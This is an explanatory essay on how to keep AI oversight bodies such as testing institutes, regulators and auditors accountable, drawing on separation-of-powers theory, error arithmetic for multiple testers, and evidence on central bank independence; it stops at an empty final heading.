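# Separation of powers and accountability in the institutions that oversee AI

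## Who oversees AI, and what it means to hold an overseer to account

Governments and some private and international bodies have begun to oversee the companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). An overseer is any body with the power to set rules for these companies, test their models, or license, penalise or stop them. Most proposals for keeping overseers in check draw on two old ideas, separation of powers and accountability. Separation of powers divides authority among people who can resist one another. Accountability requires an overseer to explain its conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences.

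Overseers need checks because a body with the power to stop a dangerous model can also use that power to punish a company the government dislikes or protect one it favours. When an order from the US Department of Commerce led the developer Anthropic to switch off two of its models in June 2026, Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* linked the episode to a wider suspicion that senior officials were picking favourites. That suspicion is not evidence of favouritism, but outsiders cannot tell a sound order from a vindictive one without the overseer's reasons, so somebody must be entitled to demand them.

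### The overseers in late 2026

Government testing institutes employ scientists to test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) for dangerous abilities, preferably before release. The UK's AI Security Institute dates from November 2023, and ten other countries have since set up similar bodies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute's staff have found dozens of vulnerabilities, but that it has no legal right to see any model. It relies on the companies' goodwill. In autumn 2026 the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and 17 days passed before access resumed. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that the institute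 "is not a regulator". The committee counted ten gaps in the British framework, including the lack of any power to halt a model's deployment.

The American counterpart, CAISSI, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). As NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* explains, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It also serves as industry's main point of contact in the US government. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.)

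Regulators, by contrast, hold legal powers over companies. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares eight jurisdictions and finds large differences in legal force. The European Union's AI Act puts binding duties on developers, and the AI Office, the European Commission and national authorities share its enforcement. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, though executive policy, older agency powers and state laws partly fill the gap. Japan has a statute but relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure instead of penalties for private companies. In October 2026, the British government tabled a clause that would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026).

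Private auditors examine a developer's safety work from outside the company. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

International panels mostly collect evidence and advise. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations General Assembly created in 2025, can publish findings but cannot inspect a company or stop a model, so it barely counts as an overseer. A treaty could change that, and the Commons committee has called for evidence on a global AI safety convention that Britain might pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027.

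### How a legislature hands over power

Legislators cannot test models or rule on each release, so they pass a statute that sets up an agency to do it. The statute sets the agency's purpose, its funding and how its head is chosen. It also lists the agency's powers, typically to write detailed rules, demand information, decide particular cases and impose penalties. Legislators keep the power to amend the statute, cut the agency's budget and summon its head for questioning.

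Bovens's article on European government, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), treats this as part of a longer chain. Voters delegate to their representatives. In a parliamentary system, the representatives delegate most of their authority to ministers, who in turn delegate to civil servants or to more or less independent agencies. Accountability runs the other way. The agency answers to the minister, the minister to parliament, and the members of parliament to the voters at election time. If any link in the chain fails, voters cannot hold the overseer to account.

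Much AI oversight has developed without a statute written for it. The British and American testing institutes work by agreement, and even the June order against Anthropic rested on export controls. This weakens accountability to the courts, which Bovens calls the least ambiguous kind because judges can measure an official's conduct against detailed legal standards. Where the legislature has set no standards, judges have little basis for assessing that conduct. A statute that grants very wide discretion, as the British clause would, leaves them in much the same position.

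Legislators should also limit which decisions they delegate. Testers can estimate how far a model would help someone build a weapon, but how much of that risk the public should bear is a political question. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee insists that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, must answer it.

### What counts as accountability

The word has become a term of praise. Bovens compares it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposes a much narrower meaning, which later sections use. Accountability in this sense is a relationship between an actor, such as an official or an agency, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. It exists when seven conditions hold:

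- an actor stands in a relationship to a particular forum;
- the actor has an obligation to come forward;
- the actor must explain and justify, and not merely release information;
- the explanation concerns the actor's own conduct;
- the forum can ask questions;
- the forum can pass judgement;
- the actor may face consequences.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability must include consequences, and some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens includes consequences because without them the actor is merely volunteering information, but he requires only that they be possible. They can be informal, such as bad publicity, and another body may impose them. Many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone, but a critical finding can lead a parliament to press a minister, who can then press the agency.

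In August 2026, Congress began asking why CAISSI had stopped publishing its findings on the safety of AI systems, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Here CAISSI is the actor and Congress is the forum. Congress controls the center's money, so it could also impose consequences. Whether it is holding the center's officials to account depends on whether they must answer and justify the decision to stop publishing.

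Transparency, which means that information is open to view, is easy to confuse with accountability. A body that holds an overseer to account can hardly work without transparency, but publication alone obliges nobody to answer questions. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not released the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Releasing it would have let outsiders read the framework without requiring any official to defend it.

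Responsibility, as a virtue, is a willingness to act fairly and with care. An official can have this virtue without being accountable to anyone. The September 2026 agreement between AI companies and the White House relies heavily on it. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the agreement as a continuation of self-regulation.

Control is the broadest of the three ideas. It covers every means of directing conduct, including orders and budgets that determine in advance what an agency will do. A president who tells a testing institute what to find controls the institute without holding it to account, because nobody has had to explain or justify anything.

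Agencies usually answer to more than one forum. Bovens lists elected politicians, courts, auditors and inspectors, professional peers, and interest groups, each of which judges by its own criteria. He calls this the problem of many eyes. Conduct that satisfies a court may still anger a legislature. Forums also face the problem of many hands, in which a decision passes through so many people that outsiders cannot tell who made it. For example, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff, who work within the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If someone then softened a finding, Congress would first have to establish who did it. A forum can get around this problem by holding the whole organisation or its head to account, but it will sometimes blame the wrong person.

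### Montesquieu and Madison on dividing power

Accountability works mainly after officials have acted, although those who expect questions may behave better beforehand. Separation of powers is meant to keep anyone from gathering enough authority to do great harm. The French philosopher Montesquieu (1748) made the classic argument for it in *Of the Laws Which Establish Political Liberty, with Regard to the Constitution*, a book of his *Spirit of the Laws*. He observed that people with power tend to use as much of it as they can, and proposed that "power should be a check to power".

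Montesquieu distinguished making laws, carrying them out and judging individual cases, and he warned against combining any of these powers. Rulers who both make and execute the law can write tyrannical laws in order to apply them tyrannically. A judge who also makes law has arbitrary control over the life and liberty of the accused. A judge who also holds executive power can act with the violence of an oppressor. He also thought that separate offices were not enough. Venice had different bodies for legislating, governing and judging, but their members all came from the same nobility, so the bodies amounted to nearly a single power.

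James Madison took up the question of motive forty years later in *The Federalist 51* (1788), which defended the draft US Constitution. He wrote that "you must first enable the government to controul the governed", and then oblige it to control itself. He considered elections the main control, but thought experience had shown that further precautions were needed. Members of each department should have as little say as possible in appointing members of the others, and should not depend on them for their pay. Above all, they needed both the legal means and a personal motive to resist encroachment, so that one official's ambition would counteract another's. Madison saw a "double security" in the American system, because the people divide power between the national government and the states, and each then divides its share among separate departments.

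Modern parliamentary democracies, including Britain, choose their ministers from the legislature and remain free, although Montesquieu predicted that liberty would end wherever legislators took over executive power. His argument for independent courts has held up much better, and nearly every democracy now accepts it.

An AI regulator that writes rules for developers, investigates them and decides whether they have broken the rules would hold all three of Montesquieu's powers on a small scale. The usual answer is to give those tasks to different bodies or offices, which is called separation of functions. Madison's argument that self-interest leads officials to resist other branches is harder to apply here. A senator has voters and a career to defend against the president, but the head of a testing office may owe both job and budget to the same minister as the enforcement office, and may have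 no reason to challenge that office.

### Four ways an overseer fails

Overseers fail through political misuse, capture, honest error and paralysis. These failures have different causes, and all of them are much older than AI.

Political misuse is the use of an overseer's powers to help friends or hurt opponents. Montesquieu's example was the state inquisitors of Venice, whom he called despotic. Informers could drop written accusations at any hour into a box shaped like a lion's mouth, and the accused faced a government whose magistrates made the laws, carried them out and judged cases. Montesquieu was arguing a case and gave no count of victims, but people had reason to fear the inquisitors even if they had not yet been accused.

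Capture occurs when an industry's own actions consistently shift its regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. A standard example is the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly between American cities and at what fares. Between 1950 and 1974, it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic services and granted none. The established airlines benefited and had argued against newcomers, but Congress also contributed by telling the board to promote the industry.

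Well-meaning overseers still make mistakes. In 1976, after an outbreak of swine flu at an army base, American health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 influenza pandemic. They vaccinated more than 40 million people, then stopped in December when doctors reported cases of a rare nerve disorder among the vaccinated. The pandemic never arrived. The officials had acted on thin evidence because people might have died while they waited for better evidence, and an AI overseer with a worrying test result would face much the same choice.

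Paralysis is the failure to act when action is due. The tribunes of ancient Rome could block the executive as well as legislation, and Montesquieu wrote that blocking the executive caused "infinite mischief", since executive business often cannot wait. Timidity can also cause paralysis. Madison doubted that an executive with an absolute veto would use it firmly enough on ordinary occasions, and feared it might be abused on extraordinary ones. Officials who are deadlocked or too timid to act can leave a dangerous model on the market.

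Fixing one of these failures can easily make another worse. Freeing an overseer from ministers' instructions protects it against political misuse, but leaves elected politicians with fewer ways to correct it if it is wrong or captured by industry. Requiring a second body to approve each order should catch some errors, but it also delays correct orders. Hiring engineers from the leading AI companies makes technical mistakes less likely, but brings in people with friends, and perhaps future jobs, in the industry.

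People disagree about whether the move to bring CAISI closer to the White House will weaken or strengthen it. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the center's findings in deference to the technology industry. Others expected the move to give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned. The move could give staff better means of testing models while also leaving them less free to publish what they find.

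## Dividing authority so that no single body decides alone

A legislature can divide authority over AI by task, as the US Congress did with authority over nuclear energy when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, or it can have several bodies judge the same question. The second approach makes it less likely that one biased or mistaken official will decide what happens to a model. But each added body also holds power, so it needs oversight too.

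### Who guards the guardians?

The Roman poet Juvenal, writing about husbands who set guards over their wives, asked who would guard the guards. His question has become a standard objection to systems of checks, and the argument behind it has three steps:

1. People who hold power will abuse it unless somebody checks them.
2. Nobody can check a powerful person without holding power too.
3. So the checker will also abuse power unless somebody else checks the checker.

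If every body that checks another must itself be checked, a country would need an auditor for its AI testing institute, a committee to watch the auditor, another body to watch the committee, and so on. No country can keep adding bodies forever, so the last body in the chain will hold unchecked power.

In his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) argued that guards can watch one another in a circle, so the chain of guards need not be endless. Suppose one guard protects a treasure, a second watches the first, and a third watches the second. If the first guard also watches the third, every guard is watched and three are enough. Democracies contain such circles. For example, police officers guard citizens, elected officials supervise the police, and citizens can vote those officials out.

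Three guards watching one another in a circle will protect a treasure only if being watched makes them behave. They could instead agree to share it. Hurwicz accepts that a normally law-abiding person may gain nothing from obeying the law when everyone else is breaking it, so a corrupt circle can be as stable as an honest one. Venice, as Montesquieu described it, came close to this because members of the same nobility filled all its separate offices.

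Someone in the circle therefore needs a reason to act against the others, and Hurwicz suggests two, ambition and conscience. As an example of ambition, he describes an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share further up. Unelected senior judicial officials organised a sting and had the staff prosecuted, which helped the officials' careers and protected them from blame. Conscience motivates people he calls "intervenors", who will not behave corruptly themselves and have enough power or standing to restrain others. He thinks such people exist but are rare. He says he is relying on casual observation, so the lecture shows that the regress can stop but not how often it does.

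A checker needs some power, but it can have much less than the body it checks. An audit office that can only publish its findings may embarrass a regulator, but it cannot shut down a company, so anyone who corrupts the audit office gains little. Britain's House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but cannot block them permanently. A court can send a decision back to an agency for better reasons without making the decision itself. In a chain of checkers where each holds less power than the body it watches, the remaining scope for abuse eventually becomes too small to justify another checker.

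Narrow powers also have drawbacks. A body that can only publish its findings depends on others to act on them. A body that can only delay decisions still has considerable power if it can delay an order against a dangerous model.

### How a voting rule trades one error for another

Even honest overseers make mistakes, and the rule for combining their votes determines which mistakes become more common. Suppose two bodies test every frontier model before release. Acting alone, each would block one harmless model in ten and clear one dangerous model in ten. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one body doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely.

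Suppose two bodies review each AI model, and each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging it, whether the model is harmless or dangerous. If both must agree to block a model, they block a harmless one only if both are wrong, which has a 1% chance (0.1 × 0.1). They let a dangerous one through if either is wrong, which has a 19% chance (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If either body can block a model alone, the chance of blocking a harmless model rises to 19%, and the chance of letting a dangerous one through falls to 1%.

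With three such bodies and a majority vote, the outcome is wrong only if two or three of them err. The probability of that is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%, whether the model is harmless or dangerous. Engineers have long used the same method. In 1962, Lyons described a version for digital computers called triple-modular redundancy, intended for space and military equipment.

| Rule for blocking a model | Harmless models blocked | Dangerous models missed |
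|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 10% | 10% |
| Both of two must agree | 1% | 19% |
| Either of two may block | 19% | 1% |
| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |

A two-of-three vote blocks fewer harmless models and misses fewer dangerous ones than a single body does, but the government has to pay for three competent testers. A government that can afford only two must decide which error is worse. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 models are dangerous. Compared with a single tester, requiring both testers to agree before blocking a model spares about 86 harmless models and lets through four or five more dangerous ones. That is better only if missing a dangerous model is less than 19 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. If it is more than 19 times as bad, letting either body block is the better rule. The break-even point is the number of harmless models for each dangerous one, so if only 5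 models in 1,000 were dangerous, it would rise to 199.

Legislators can change the voting rule without meaning to. If a state regulator may act while its federal counterpart hesitates, either regulator alone can block an action for everyone in that state.

### Why two testers may fail together

All these figures depend on the failures being independent. McCormack's *Rechtin on Ultraquality* reproduces a passage by Eberhardt Rechtin, the engineer who designed NASA's network for communicating with distant spacecraft. Rechtin called the algebra of spare parts "deceptively simple" because multiplying the two failure rates gives the right answer only if the failures are independent.

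Statisticians measure the link between two bodies' errors with a correlation, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the bodies always err together. For two bodies with error rate *p* and correlation *r*, the chance that both are wrong is *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). With an error rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%, instead of 1%. Requiring both to agree would then block 5.5% of harmless models and still miss 14.5% of dangerous ones. Majority voting suffers too. If three bodies shared a single judgement half the time and judged independently the other half, their error rate would be 6.4% instead of 2.8%. (The correlation of 0.5 is an illustration and not a measurement of any real testers.)

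Two institutes can make the same mistakes if they rely on the same data or suppliers. If a developer gives both the same incomplete records of a model's behaviour, both will overlook whatever the records leave out. They might also buy their biology questions from the same contractor, and if the contractor forgot a route to a dangerous pathogen, neither institute would test for it. If both use the same AI model to grade the answers, both might inherit its mistakes. The British and American institutes already share one weakness, since both depend on developers' cooperation for access to models.

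Testers with different methods, different suppliers and their own access to the model would be more independent, even if they shared a building, than testers with only separate offices and budgets.

### Redundancy and neglect

In a 1969 essay, the political scientist Martin Landau argued that public agencies should have redundancy, meaning parts that would be superfluous if nothing ever went wrong. Reformers often treat such duplication in government as waste. The essay opens with a pilot who safely landed an airliner with a faulty rudder because other features of the aircraft made up for it, and Landau attributed the reliability of airliners to redundancy.

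Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) reproduces passages arguing that any plan is an experiment, so managers who do not know the best course should try several at once and keep them separate to compare the results. The passages also argue that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors. A government with one AI tester has this problem, because a clean result could mean either a safe model or a poor test. Two independent testers with 10% error rates would disagree about 18% of models, and officials would know from each disagreement that one of them was wrong. If the testers' errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would disagree about only 9% of models, making shared errors harder to notice.

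Duplicate agencies are rarely created for Landau's reasons. Doran, in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011), traces American duplication mainly to congressional committees, which protect their territory by creating and keeping programmes they can supervise. More than a dozen federal agencies share responsibility for food safety. Agencies that multiply this way can be expensive to coordinate, and nobody has designed them to fail independently.

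Adding checkers can also make each of them less careful. Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that posting more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001 could increase the danger. Donald Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, illustrates Sagan's three reasons. First, supposedly separate safeguards can share a weakness. The hydraulic lines of a DC-10 airliner all ran through one part of the fuselage, and an accident there destroyed every line. Second, people shirk when they expect others to do the work. More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because switches were installed upside down. Third, people who feel safer take greater risks. An AI developer might release a less thoroughly tested model because two public institutes were going to examine it.

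If either of two testers can block a model, adding the second can help even if both become less careful. Two independent testers who each miss 10% of dangerous models together miss 1%. If each relaxed and missed 20%, they would together miss 4%, which is still better than the 10% missed by one careful tester. They would do worse than that single tester only if each missed more than about 32%.

*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, by the security scholar Matthew Bunn (2004), shows how much Sagan's result depends on one assumption. In Sagan's model of shirking, a single guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force is most effective with two guards and useless with six. When Bunn instead assumed that each extra guard cut the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, the force peaked at five guards and never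 collapsed. With a 5% cut, it quickly became almost perfect. No public data could show which assumption was right, so Bunn proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already staged. AI overseers could collect similar data by giving testers a model with a known hidden danger and recording who finds it.

Bunn also warned that hiring guards in a hurry can lower standards and shorten training. A second AI testing institute might have the same problem, since it would compete with the first institute and the AI companies for specialists.

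Reviewers may take less care when they know others will also check the work. *Too Many Steps of Review?*, a Law & Liberty essay by a former head of a university department, describes documents that sometimes passed through many offices with glaring errors intact because everyone assumed somebody else would read them. Legislators may likewise pass a careless bill, expecting the other chamber, the president or the courts to catch the mistakes. According to the essay, this happens only occasionally, and American judges review ordinary economic laws leniently partly to discourage it. AI testers would be less able to rely on one another if each had to submit its findings before seeing anyone else's.

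### A separate branch for supervision

Even careful officials may lack a motive to check another branch of government. Madison expected legislators to defend their institution against the president, but members of the president's own party often defend the president instead. The American legal scholar Mark Tushnet cites this weakness in arguing for another branch of government, made up of bodies such as electoral commissions, audit offices and anti-corruption agencies. Another legal scholar, Bruce Ackerman, has proposed an "integrity branch" that would watch continuously for corruption and similar abuses, with well-paid members whose salaries politicians could not cut.

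*Beyond Individual Accountability* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2024) describes how the Chinese revolutionary leader Sun Yat-sen, in the early twentieth century, wanted a "control power" separate from the legislature and the executive. He worried that legislators might be too quick to impeach a president from a rival party and never impeach one from their own. Taiwan partly adopted his scheme, and its Control Yuan can audit the government, censure or impeach officials, and propose corrective measures.

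Bogiatzis-Gibbons would apply the control power to governments' own use of AI, for example in welfare or policing. A separate body could restrict or stop a particular system within limits fixed by law. Sun wanted voters to elect the controllers, though Taiwan no longer elects them, and Bogiatzis-Gibbons suggests that a board chosen by the legislature would be more practical. The same kind of body could supervise an AI regulator, although he does not argue for this.

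Taiwan's experience offers some support for a supervisory body with narrow powers. The Control Yuan can impeach a civil servant, but a court then decides on any punishment, so its members cannot end a career on their own. Such a body still depends on the people who fill its seats, however. From early 2005 to mid-2008 the Control Yuan had no members because the opposition majority in the legislature would not vote on the president's nominees.

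A less drastic approach builds suspicion into ordinary institutions. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that people can trust democratic governments because regular elections, independent courts and divided powers already assume that officials may misbehave. Scholarship on the EU's AI Act has condensed his list of democratic safeguards into six principles of institutionalised distrust for the people who oversee AI systems:

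- justification: overseers show, preferably with test results, that they can do the job;
- periodic mandates: auditors rotate, so that none comes to depend on repeat business from one developer;
- collective decisions: several people decide together, which limits the harm a corrupt member can do;
- limited competence: no institution may keep expanding its powers, and others with similar expertise can check its work;
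- justiciability and accountability: people can challenge bad decisions through appeals, complaints or the courts;
- transparency: the public can see how the oversight works and how well it performs.

These principles can conflict. Rotation makes auditors harder to capture, but it also removes them just as they learn how a developer's systems work. The number of people who share a decision also matters. The AI Act requires at least two people to confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it. A second person reduces false matches but will reject some true ones, and when the two disagree, neither side has a majority.

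### The risks that checks create

In *Optimizing Constitutionalism* (2014), Adrian Vermeule criticizes the reasoning behind many of these designs. He argues that constitution-makers focus on one kind of abuse and add safeguards against it without considering the new risks those safeguards create. Some precautions are futile because the people they bind ignore them. Others sacrifice something valuable, such as a government's ability to act. The both-must-agree rule clearly creates a new risk, since it reduces wrongful blocks from 10% to 1% but nearly doubles the number of missed dangers.

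Precautions can even produce the abuse they were meant to prevent. Ackerman proposed that a president's emergency powers should lapse unless successively larger majorities in the legislature renewed them. Vermeule replies that legislators would grant the powers more freely at the start, knowing that a stricter vote was coming. He also suggests that constant monitoring may drive public-spirited people out of office and leave the posts to those who deserve suspicion, and that checks may block reform for so long that a frustrated public welcomes a dictator. Vermeule admits that the danger of dictatorship is remote and that scholars dispute the Latin American evidence for it. Turley observes in a critical review, *A Fox in the Hedges*, that Vermeule still returns to this danger repeatedly.

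Vermeule recommends weighing both the risks of acting and the risks of failing to act, an approach he calls the "mature position". He accepts that a government able to do anything useful will sometimes abuse its power, and he often prefers to correct abuses case by case after they occur.

Defenders of strict precautions reply that a rule fixed in advance will do better than officials' case-by-case judgement, because real officials weigh risks badly. They may be too optimistic or give in to a powerful industry. Vermeule answers that some judges fear subversion too much while others fear government abuse too much, and that a rule correcting one bias can worsen the other. He would accept a strict rule if an even-handed review of all the biases supported it.

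A stronger defence is that some abuses cannot be remedied afterwards. Vermeule himself notes, when summarising the case for precautions, that officials may use their power to disable whoever might have stopped them. This is a good reason to divide powers that could entrench their holder, but it does not favour inaction in general, because the harm from a dangerous model may be just as hard to reverse.

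The number of bodies that should have to agree depends on the power being used. A mistaken report does comparatively little damage, so one body can publish its findings alone. Officials can lift a short halt once better evidence arrives, which favours letting either of two bodies impose one. Permanent bans and ruinous fines are hard to undo and tempting to misuse, so there is a good case for requiring two bodies to agree on them, provided they do not buy their tests from the same supplier or take orders from the same minister.

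## Independence from politicians, and the case from central banks

Two overseers that answer to the same minister will probably give way to the same pressure. A legislature can reduce that risk by making an overseer independent. In this section, "independent" means free from politicians' day-to-day direction; freedom from the companies an overseer regulates is a separate matter. Central banks are the best-studied example. Most rich democracies let unelected officials set interest rates, although voters care a great deal about the results. Economists have a mathematical argument for this arrangement and decades of data to test it on.

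### The parts of independence

An agency can be independent in some respects and not in others. One respect is appointment, which covers who chooses its leaders, how long they serve and who can dismiss them (the issue in *Trump v. Cook*, a case about a Federal Reserve governor). The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* (2007) describes an index that measures whether someone other than the government picks the head of the central bank and whether the head serves for more than five years. The US Federal Reserve meets neither criterion, but it ranks fifth among 21 advanced economies on another index.

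Politicians can also influence regulators through their budgets. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* contrasts three American financial regulators. Congress reviews the Securities and Exchange Commission's budget every year and can use the review to influence policy. The Federal Reserve sets its own budget, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve. But secure funding did not protect the bureau from political influence. After the 2016 election, the president's budget director became its acting head and sharply changed its direction.

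An agency is free to make rules if it can issue them without a minister's approval. In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to send important draft rules to the White House for review, but exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. Freedom to litigate means an agency can go to court with its own lawyers. The US Justice Department conducts most agencies' cases unless Congress provides otherwise, so an AI regulator might find a company in breach but fail to persuade the department to sue.

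Economists also distinguish instrument independence from goal independence. A central bank has instrument independence if it can choose the interest rate, even if the government sets its inflation target. It has goal independence only if it can also choose the target. Arguments for central bank independence are usually about instrument independence.

These protections can look stronger on paper than they are in practice, and scholars disagree on how to score even the written rules. One index in the Congressional Research Service's comparison gives the United States 12 points and Greece 4, while another puts Greece slightly ahead. Eijffinger and de Haan, in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability*, find striking differences between indexes for some banks, although most of the indexes derive from a common source. Some researchers therefore count how often central bank governors lose their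 jobs, but a governor who gives in to pressure may keep the post for years. Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, recounts that when President Nixon swore in his friend Arthur Burns as chairman of the Federal Reserve in 1970, he joked that he respected Burns's independence but hoped Burns would independently conclude that the president was right.

### Why a government might tie its own hands

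The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the underlying problem in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon developed it into a standard model of inflation in 1983. Firms and workers agree on wages before they know how fast prices will rise. If prices then rise faster than they expected, wages lag behind, firms hire more people and output goes up:

*y* = *yn* + *a*(*π* − *πe*)

Here *y* is output, *yn* is its normal level, *π* is inflation, *πe* is the inflation people expected, and *a* measures how strongly a surprise affects output. The policymaker dislikes inflation but would like output to exceed its normal level by an amount *k*, perhaps because taxes or labour laws keep normal output too low. The policymaker tries to minimise this loss:

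*π*² + *λ*(*y* − *yn* − *k*)²

The weight *λ* shows how much the policymaker cares about output compared with inflation. Under discretion, meaning that the policymaker chooses afresh each time, the result follows in three steps:

1. Wages are already in place, so the policymaker takes *πe* as given and minimises *π*² + *λ*(*a*(*π* − *πe*) − *k*)².
2. Setting the derivative with respect to *π* to zero gives *π* = *aλ*(*k* − *a*(*π* − *πe*)).
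3. People understand the policymaker's incentive and expect the inflation that will follow, so *πe* = *π*. The surprise disappears, which leaves *π* = *aλk* and *y* = *yn*.

The country gets inflation of *aλk* and no extra output. With *a* = 1, *λ* = 1 and *k* = 4, and with inflation and output in per cent, the possible outcomes are:

| Situation | Inflation | Output above normal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
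| Policymaker keeps a promise of zero inflation | 0% | 0% | 16 |
| Public believes the promise and policymaker breaks it | 2% | 2% | 8 |
| Public expects the policymaker to give in | 4% | 0% | 32 |

Keeping the promise leads to a better outcome than discretion does, but once the public believes the promise, the policymaker can do even better by breaking it. Economists call this time inconsistency. Nobody in the model is corrupt or foolish, and the policymaker may want exactly what the public wants, so electing better politicians would not help.

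Kenneth Rogoff's 1985 remedy is an independent central banker who gives output less weight than society does. If the banker's *λ* is 0.25 instead of 1, inflation falls from 4% to 1%, but the banker also responds less to shocks. Suppose an oil crisis would cut output by 2% after firms have agreed on wages. A banker with a *λ* of 1 would let inflation rise by one extra percentage point, limiting the fall in output to 1%. The stricter banker would allow only 0.4 points, and output would fall by 1.6%. Rogoff's ideal banker therefore dislikes inflation more than society does but still cares about output.

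Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, quotes the economist Bennett McCallum's objection that if governments cannot commit themselves to low inflation, they cannot commit themselves to leaving the central bank alone either. Delegation helps only if taking the power back is slow, damaging or embarrassing for the government.

### The evidence from central banks

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Countries with politically controlled central banks had higher and more variable inflation, but growth and unemployment differed little, so independence did not seem to harm the economy. The study relied on scatter diagrams and did not allow for other differences between the countries. It also mixed years of fixed exchange rates, when central banks had less freedom to choose their own policy, with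 years of floating ones.

The Congressional Research Service later concluded that, in industrial countries, limits on central banks' lending to governments were the kind of independence that mattered most, and that rules isolating the board from politics had a negligible effect. This weakens the analogy with AI, because nobody would ask an AI regulator to finance a government's deficit. The regulator would mainly need protections, such as isolating its board from politics, for which this older evidence is poor.

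Posen doubted that central bank independence causes low inflation. He argued that banks and other financial firms dislike inflation, and that they secure both an independent central bank and low inflation where they are united and politically effective. He tested this on 17 rich countries and then on a larger group that included 15 developing ones. After he accounted for the financial sector's opposition to inflation, independence no longer predicted the inflation rate.

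Campillo and Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, examined 62 countries from 1973 to 1994. Among the 18 richest, an increase of one standard deviation in central bank independence was associated with inflation about 1.2 percentage points lower. After adjusting for other factors, such as openness to trade, government debt and past inflation, the difference shrank to about half a point and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the poorer countries, independence was not associated with lower inflation even before the adjustments. These results seriously weaken the simple comparison, but they do not show that independence is useless. Eighteen countries are too few to separate nine influences reliably, and adjusting for past inflation may remove part of the effect if independence had already kept inflation low.

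Newer studies follow countries as their institutions change. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque used data on 155 countries from 1972 to 2023 and found that legal reforms strengthened monetary discipline, and that large reforms took ten years to reach their full effect. The gains in credibility seem modest. Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026) reports a European Central Bank estimate that an average reform raised credibility by 6% after ten years, measured by how closely inflation matched its target.

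Appointments may matter more than the older indexes suggested. *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) examines 132 changes of governor in 28 economies since 2000. Inflation was higher and more volatile under governors appointed for political reasons, and short-term interest rates fell after such an appointment was announced.

To measure political pressure directly, Drechsel searched American presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials, including 160 under Nixon and only 6 under Clinton. The number of contacts alone is weak evidence of pressure, because a president may simply want advice during a recession. Drechsel therefore focused on late 1971, when Nixon wanted easier money before the next year's election and met Burns, the Federal Reserve's chairman,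 17 times in each of two successive quarters. Burns recorded in his diary that the president sent him a stern letter and demanded faster growth in the money supply. Before the election, 20 of the 22 dissenting votes on the Federal Reserve's policy committee favoured a tighter policy than the one it adopted, whereas 12 of the 17 dissents after the election favoured an easier one.

Drechsel used that episode to identify similar pressure in the rest of the data. He estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, raises the price level by about 7% over the following decade, and he finds little sign of any gain in output. His method assumes that prices rise in the first two quarters, so only the later rise is a finding. The estimates are also rough. Even the 68% probability bands exclude zero only at some dates, and the output estimate is too imprecise to rule out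 a gain.

Together, the studies provide better evidence against political interference than for any particular legal protection. They also concern central banks, which have an unusually clear task.

### Tucker's tests applied to an AI safety regulator

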